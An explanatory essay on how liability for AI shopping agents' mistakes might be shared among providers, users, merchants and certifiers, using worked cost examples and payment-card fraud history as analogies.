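When an agent reads a hotel's cancellation terms or stops to ask the user, the check costs the provider money and slows the agent down. A provider that loses nothing when its agent makes a mistake has little reason to require such checks. The rule that decides who pays for mistakes therefore also affects how many mistakes happen. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* first examines how liability changes the precautions people take, and then how it compensates victims.

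### Adding up precautions and losses

Economists usually compare liability rules by adding what everyone spends on precautions to the losses that still happen. The best rule gives the lowest total. Some mistakes remain under that rule, because preventing them would cost more than the losses they cause.

In an invented example, 2% of an agent's purchases go wrong and each mistake costs $1,000, so the average loss is $20 a purchase. The provider can add a confirmation step that costs $3 a purchase and cuts the error rate to 0.5%. Alternatively, the user can check each purchase, which takes $8 worth of time and cuts the rate to 1%.

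| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Error rate | Average loss | Total per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 2% | $20 | $20 |
| The user | $8 | 1% | $10 | $18 |
| The provider | $3 | 0.5% | $5 | $8 |

If the user bears the losses, the user will check, because $8 worth of time avoids $10 of losses. The provider gains nothing from its $3 step and may leave it out, in which case the check and the remaining losses total $18. If the provider bears the losses, it will spend $3 to avoid $15 of them, and its step and the remaining losses total $8. The provider may well add the whole $8 to its price, but the user is still $10 better off. Doing both would be wasteful, because if the user's check caught half of the errors that got past the provider, it would save $2.50 and cost $8.

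The user and the provider could reach the cheaper result under either rule, but only if users knew how often each agent makes mistakes and what its terms say. A user who bears the losses would save $13 a purchase if the provider added its step, and so should be willing to pay $3 for it. But Gillette and Walt accept, in *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems*, that many people choose a means of payment for convenience, without knowing its rules on losses. People probably choose agents in a similar way, so competition is unlikely to correct a bad rule quickly.

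The result would reverse if the user could check a familiar grocery order for $1 and cut the error rate to 0.5%. The total would then be $6, and the user should bear the loss. Gillette and Walt make a similar point about fraud. The party best placed to prevent it may differ from one payment system to another, so a single rule would sometimes place the loss on the wrong party.

### Cooter and Rubin's three principles

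In 1987 Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin published a theory of how banks and their customers should share payment losses. The theory rests on three principles, which Facciolo's *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses* calls loss spreading, loss reduction and loss imposition.

Loss spreading means placing a loss on whoever can absorb it most easily. If one purchase in 200 goes wrong, a provider can collect $5 from each of 200 users instead of leaving one of them to lose $1,000. Most people would rather pay $5 than risk losing $1,000, particularly if they need that money for rent.

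Under loss reduction, the loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Facciolo quotes another scholar, Ronald Mann, who thinks payment law mostly assumes that the best way to reduce losses is to improve the system's design, which only the operator controls. The same is true of AI agents, because a provider can fix the underlying fault for every user, while a user checking a purchase can catch only that one error.

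Loss imposition is about how much it costs to apply the rule. An inquiry into who was careless can easily cost more than a $1,900 hotel room, but a rule that the customer pays the first $50 is simple to apply.

Cooter and Rubin concluded that the bank should bear the whole loss if only the bank could have reduced it. If the consumer could have reduced it too, they favoured dividing the loss, with "a relatively low limit on the consumer portion". Both rules would apply regardless of who had been careless.

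Some mistakes, such as the 0.5% in the example, will remain after everyone has taken sensible precautions. Rogers argues in *The Basic Principle of Loss Allocation for Unauthorized Checks* that payment law already places unpreventable losses on the companies that provide the payment system. An AI provider doesn't usually run a payment system, but the same reasoning applies because the provider can spread the loss and may later find a way to prevent similar losses.

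### Why the user might bear a share

Full refunds can make users less careful. Suppose a vague instruction saves the user effort worth $1 but raises the error rate by one percentage point, which adds $10 to the average loss. If the provider pays for everything, the user keeps the $1 saving and the provider bears the extra $10. The total rises from $8 to $17, almost as high as when the user bears the whole loss.

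Making the user bear part of each loss can solve this. A vague instruction adds a 1% chance of having to pay that share, so the user gains by writing clearly if the share is more than $100. With a share of $150, a vague instruction saves the user $1 but costs them $1.50 on average. The provider pays the other $850 and still has good reason to confirm purchases, because doing so costs it $3 and saves it $12.75. The total returns to $8.

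Mann describes a reason why users may not need to bear a share of the loss. People may stay careful even when they can get a full refund, because claiming it is a nuisance and they can't be sure the bank will pay. If a user would pay $150 to avoid the forms and phone calls, the nuisance encourages as much care as a $150 share of the loss would. But it is a worse way to encourage care, because nobody benefits from the time users spend on claims, and some people with good claims will give up.

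Making users bear a share of the loss is meant to encourage them to give clear instructions, so it has little purpose when the instruction was already clear. The user who asked for a refundable room at no more than $600 had already taken that care. A sensible rule would therefore waive the user's share when the agent broke a recorded limit and keep it for other complaints.

### Five rules compared

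The table applies the same figures to five possible rules. It assumes that the user and the provider don't bargain and that the user's share is $150.

| Rule | What people do | Total per purchase |
|---|---|---|
| The user pays | The user writes clearly and checks; the provider doesn't confirm | $18 |
| The provider pays | The provider confirms; the user writes vaguely | $17 |
| The provider pays above a user share | The provider confirms; the user writes clearly | $8 |
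| The merchant pays | The provider doesn't confirm; the user writes vaguely | $29 |
| Fault decides | The provider confirms and the user writes clearly, if users can enforce the rule | $8 plus the cost of disputes |

If the user bears the loss, agents stay cheap and small developers can enter the market with little capital. Nobody makes false refund claims, because the provider owes no refunds. But the provider has reason to confirm purchases only if mistakes hurt its reputation, and careless developers can enter the market as easily as careful ones. Poorer users do worst under this rule. They may be able to afford the agent but not a $1,000 mistake, so they have to check every purchase or do without the agent.

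If the provider pays, users will see more confirmation prompts, perhaps too many. Suppose that $1 of the $3 confirmation step is the provider's cost and $2 is the user's time. On a purchase where a mistake would cost $100, the step avoids $1.50 of losses on average. The provider would add it to save 50 cents, even though the step costs $3 in total. Prices would also rise. With a flat subscription, someone who orders $40 of groceries would help pay for mistakes on other people's holidays, so a charge based on the value of purchases would be fairer to poorer users. A large provider could absorb a run of bad bookings that would ruin a small one. Some users would falsely claim that the agent had disobeyed them, so the provider would have a reason to keep good records of their instructions, which could disprove such claims.

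Making the user bear the first $150 of a loss lowers the price and discourages false claims, since a smaller claim would bring the user nothing. But a provider whose agent mostly buys groceries would almost never pay, and a $150 loss hurts a poor user much more than a rich one. A percentage would work better for small purchases. At 15%, the user would bear $150 of a $1,000 loss but only $6 of a $40 one, though small developers would still need enough money to pay the rest. Schneier's *Eliminating Externalities in Financial Security* offers credit cards as evidence that dividing losses works, because card companies are liable for fraud above the first $50 and have built many systems to detect it. That evidence is weakened by the fact that card issuers can recover much of the money from merchants.

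Making the merchant pay gives the worst result in the example. The provider and the user have no reason to take care, and the hotel, which can't see the user's instruction, can only add its own prompts, refuse agents or raise its prices. If agents placed a tenth of its orders and each lost $30 on average, the hotel would have to add $3 to every bill. Guests who have never used an agent would pay this too, and they may be poorer than those who do. Small developers would benefit at the expense of small hotels, which would also have no record to disprove a false claim. The rule makes sense mainly when the merchant caused the mistake, for instance by misdescribing its cancellation terms.

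Under a fault rule, the provider pays if it failed to take reasonable care, and otherwise the user bears the loss. In theory, this gives both of them good reason to be careful, and a false claim fails if the provider can show that it took care. But somebody has to decide each dispute, and Rubin argues in *The Code, the Consumer, and the Institutional Structure of the Common Law* that relying on lawsuits often stops consumers from claiming at all and lets merchants outspend those who do. If only one in ten users with a good case pursued it, leaving out the $3 step would cost the provider an average of $2 a purchase. The provider would therefore leave the step out, and the result would be much the same as if the user bore the loss. Legal costs would burden poorer users and small developers most.

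Even if users could enforce a fault rule, the price of using an agent would leave out part of the cost. It would cover the $3 step but not the remaining $5 of average losses, which would fall on users. Someone who gains $6 by delegating a purchase might do so without realising that it costs $8 on average. If the provider paid for those losses, the price would include the full cost.

A fault rule would also encourage providers to collect approvals as evidence against their users. The security researcher Ross Anderson (2012) describes how this happened with the passwords that Visa and Mastercard introduced for online purchases. Merchants adopted the passwords in return for lower fees and better protection in disputes. In many countries, cardholders then had to bear the loss from disputed payments because someone had used their password. A provider could similarly use a tap on an approval screen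 to make the user bear the loss.

### Disputed cash withdrawals in Britain and America

American and British banks once had very different rules for customers who denied making a cash-machine withdrawal. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* reports that an American court believed a customer over the bank's experts, and the Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed transactions unless the bank could prove that the customer was cheating. British banks in the early 1990s insisted that their systems were never at fault, and told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or had been robbed by a friend or relative.

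The American rule invited false claims, but Anderson cites an estimate that these cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. The rule also encouraged banks to adopt better security, including video cameras. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. According to Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard*, banks there grew careless and suffered much more fraud than American banks, despite spending more on security.

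British banks also failed to learn how often their systems went wrong. In June 1992 the responsible minister said that errors affected at most one in 1.5 million withdrawals. As hundreds of customers pursued a lawsuit, the official figure rose to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000. Anderson guessed that it was one in 10,000. At that rate, a person who used a cash machine every week for 50 years would have about a one in four chance of an error. Branch staff sent complaining customers away and banks kept no central record of complaints, so they could not monitor patterns of fraud. Dishonest employees also knew they were unlikely to get caught.

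This comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and Anderson was advising the customers in the lawsuit. The later paper relies on the same survey, so it adds little independent support. But the explanation is plausible and fits AI agents well, because a provider that can dismiss complaints has little reason to count them. The low cost of false claims may be less relevant to agents, because a user need only say that the agent misunderstood, while a customer who disputes a withdrawal has to deny making it.

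### Chip cards and the 2015 liability shift

In 2015 the American card networks changed their liability rules to promote chip cards, which are harder to copy than magnetic stripes. No government required the change. Cooper and Zywicki's *Chips, PINs, and the Law and Economics of Payment Card Fraud* explains that merchants or issuers that didn't adopt the chip became liable for fraud losses.

The shift's effect on fraud was disappointing. Hayashi (2026) reports in a Kansas City Fed briefing that fraud with counterfeit debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard did not decline between 2015 and 2021. It then fell slightly, to $8 per $10,000 of in-person purchases in 2023. On the smaller debit networks, it fell until 2021 and then rose. In-person fraud of all kinds on networks such as Visa and Mastercard came to $14.20 per $10,000 in 2023, compared with $1 on credit and debit cards in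 Australia. These figures don't prove that the shift failed, because American losses might have been even higher without chips.

Chips also don't protect a card number typed into a website. After Europe adopted them, the share of card fraud involving payments made online, by phone or by post rose from 46% in 2008 to 66% in 2013, according to Fortune (2015). Part of that increase may reflect a fall in other fraud, but criminals also had good reason to switch to payments that chips didn't protect.

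The liability shift rewarded merchants and banks for adopting one device, whether or not total losses fell. Card networks could repeat this mistake with agents by protecting any provider that uses signed mandates. Providers would then adopt mandates quickly but have little reason to prevent errors that a mandate doesn't catch, such as booking the non-refundable room at $590.

### Bargaining power and losses

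In *Private Disordering*, Levitin (2011) argues that card networks often place fraud losses on whichever party will tolerate them, even if that party can do little to prevent fraud. A hotel that stopped accepting Visa would lose many guests, so it may accept an unfavourable rule. A network that needs to attract AI providers might likewise make hotels pay for the providers' mistakes.

Debit card losses have moved in the direction expected from this argument. The table shows what each group lost to fraud per $10,000 of payments, calculated from the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* (2025), which covers the larger American issuers.

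| Who bore the loss | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | $2.99 | $8.80 |
| Issuers | $4.66 | $4.99 |
| Cardholders | Less than $0.15 | $3.84 |
| Total | $7.80 | $17.63 |

Fraud more than doubled, but issuers lost only slightly more per dollar of payments. Nearly all of the increase fell on merchants and cardholders. This doesn't prove Levitin right about the cause, because merchants' losses would probably have risen without any change in the rules. Merchants usually bear the fraud on purchases made without the card present, and those purchases grew from 9.6% of debit card transactions in 2009 to 34.4% in 2023. It is less clear why cardholders now lose so much more, and Hayashi suggests studying which consumers are affected.

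*Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* defends the networks' private rules. It argues that no outside public body is likely to know enough to design a better way of preventing losses, and that merchants will eventually refuse cards that cost them too much. The argument is stronger for banks and merchants, which deal with each other every day, than for AI providers, because the networks' published rules don't make providers pay for their agents' mistakes.

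Levitin (2015), in *Commentary*, is also wary of the rules that protect consumers, because people who don't pay for fraud care little about small differences in security. A restaurant may therefore adopt a faster but less secure payment method to shorten its lunch queue, while other merchants and banks bear some of the resulting fraud losses. Users who always get refunds might likewise choose the fastest agent over the most careful one. But if the provider has to pay those refunds, a careless agent becomes more expensive to run, and users don't need to judge its safety themselves.

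### The responsibility table in *Delegation Rights*

Losses from card fraud usually have to fall on an innocent party because, as *An examination of the fraud liability shift* notes, the fraudster is unavailable to pay. When an AI agent breaks a limit, the responsible company is much easier to find. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) would hold that company responsible as part of a wider scheme for letting agents use people's online accounts. Under the scheme, independent experts might certify an agent as safe, and a website could not then refuse it merely because it was automated.

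They suggest placing responsibility on whoever can best prevent, monitor or control the risk, though their model doesn't produce a single best liability rule. The first two columns below summarise their table, and the third applies it to hotel bookings.

| Party | Main responsibilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Exceeding the user's authority, ignoring limits or withdrawn permission, unsafe automation, privacy breaches, missing logs and misleading claims of compliance | The agent books the $1,900 room |
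| Website hosting the account | Excluding certified agents arbitrarily or to favour its own products, giving no recorded reasons, and negligent security | A booking site blocks the agent to promote its own |
| User | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent, giving fraudulent instructions, using the agent unlawfully and knowingly overriding required warnings | The user dismisses a warning that the room exceeds the cap |
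| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt review, unmanaged conflicts of interest and failing to update standards after known risks | The certifier approves the agent without any test of price limits |

The provider would clearly be responsible for the $1,900 room. The table is less clear about honest mistakes by users. Someone who types $6,000 instead of $600 has not given a fraudulent instruction, but the agent has not exceeded its authority either. The table also does not assign the loss from a non-refundable $590 room when the user never mentioned refunds. Those losses would presumably stay with the user. Settling such cases with a fixed user share would cost less than arguing about whether the automation was "unsafe".

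### Providers that can't afford to pay

Liability encourages a company to take care only if it has enough money to lose. Suppose a small developer has $50,000, and each year there is a 20% chance that a faulty software update causes 500 wrong purchases of $1,000 each. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. Testing updates would cost $20,000 and prevent the fault, so the developer ought to do it. But the developer can't lose more than $50,000, so its own expected loss is only $10,000, and it saves money by skipping the tests. If the fault then occurs, the users recover at most $50,000 of their $500,000.

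A bond is money or a guarantee that the developer must provide in advance to pay for later claims. A $500,000 bond would make the developer face the whole loss and give it good reason to test. But a company with $50,000 can't put up that much itself, and a guarantor would want payment and perhaps security. A $50,000 bond would mainly stop the owner from spending the money before users could claim it. Large bonds would therefore protect users but exclude many small developers, including careful ones.

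Insurance requires less money upfront. An insurer might charge this developer more than $100,000 a year if it didn't test its updates and far less if it did, which would make the $20,000 for testing worth spending. This works only if the insurer can verify the tests. Otherwise, the developer would pay the same premium either way and have even less reason to test. An insurer can reduce this problem by making the developer pay the first part of each loss, but that part can't exceed what the developer owns.

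Zhang and Xu suggest that risky providers might need insurance or a bond before they can get certification. This requirement would work best for ordinary, scattered mistakes, because an insurer can predict the losses and spread them across many customers. It would work less well if an error in one underlying model led to claims against hundreds of providers at once. An insurer might limit its total payout because of that risk, and users would again bear the rest. Insurers also need data to set their prices. Levitin thinks that poor data on fraud has held back markets for sharing payment risk, and there is even less data on agents' mistakes.

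Xu, who proposed the escrow scheme for agents, suggests that an agent with no assets could pledge its reputation instead of money. Its reputation would be a score based on its past work, and the agent would lose some of it if it failed to honour a deal. That might encourage a developer that wants more business to be careful. But lowering the score wouldn't recover the lost $1,900, and a dishonest developer could start again with a new agent.

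The provider's liability insurance also covers only what the provider owes. If its terms validly limit the user's claim to $100, the insurer will pay no more than $100. Insurance that covers the user directly, or a guarantee like the one American Express plans, could pay for the whole room despite that limit. But the provider would still have little reason to improve its agent unless the insurer could recover the money from it or charge more to cover careless agents.
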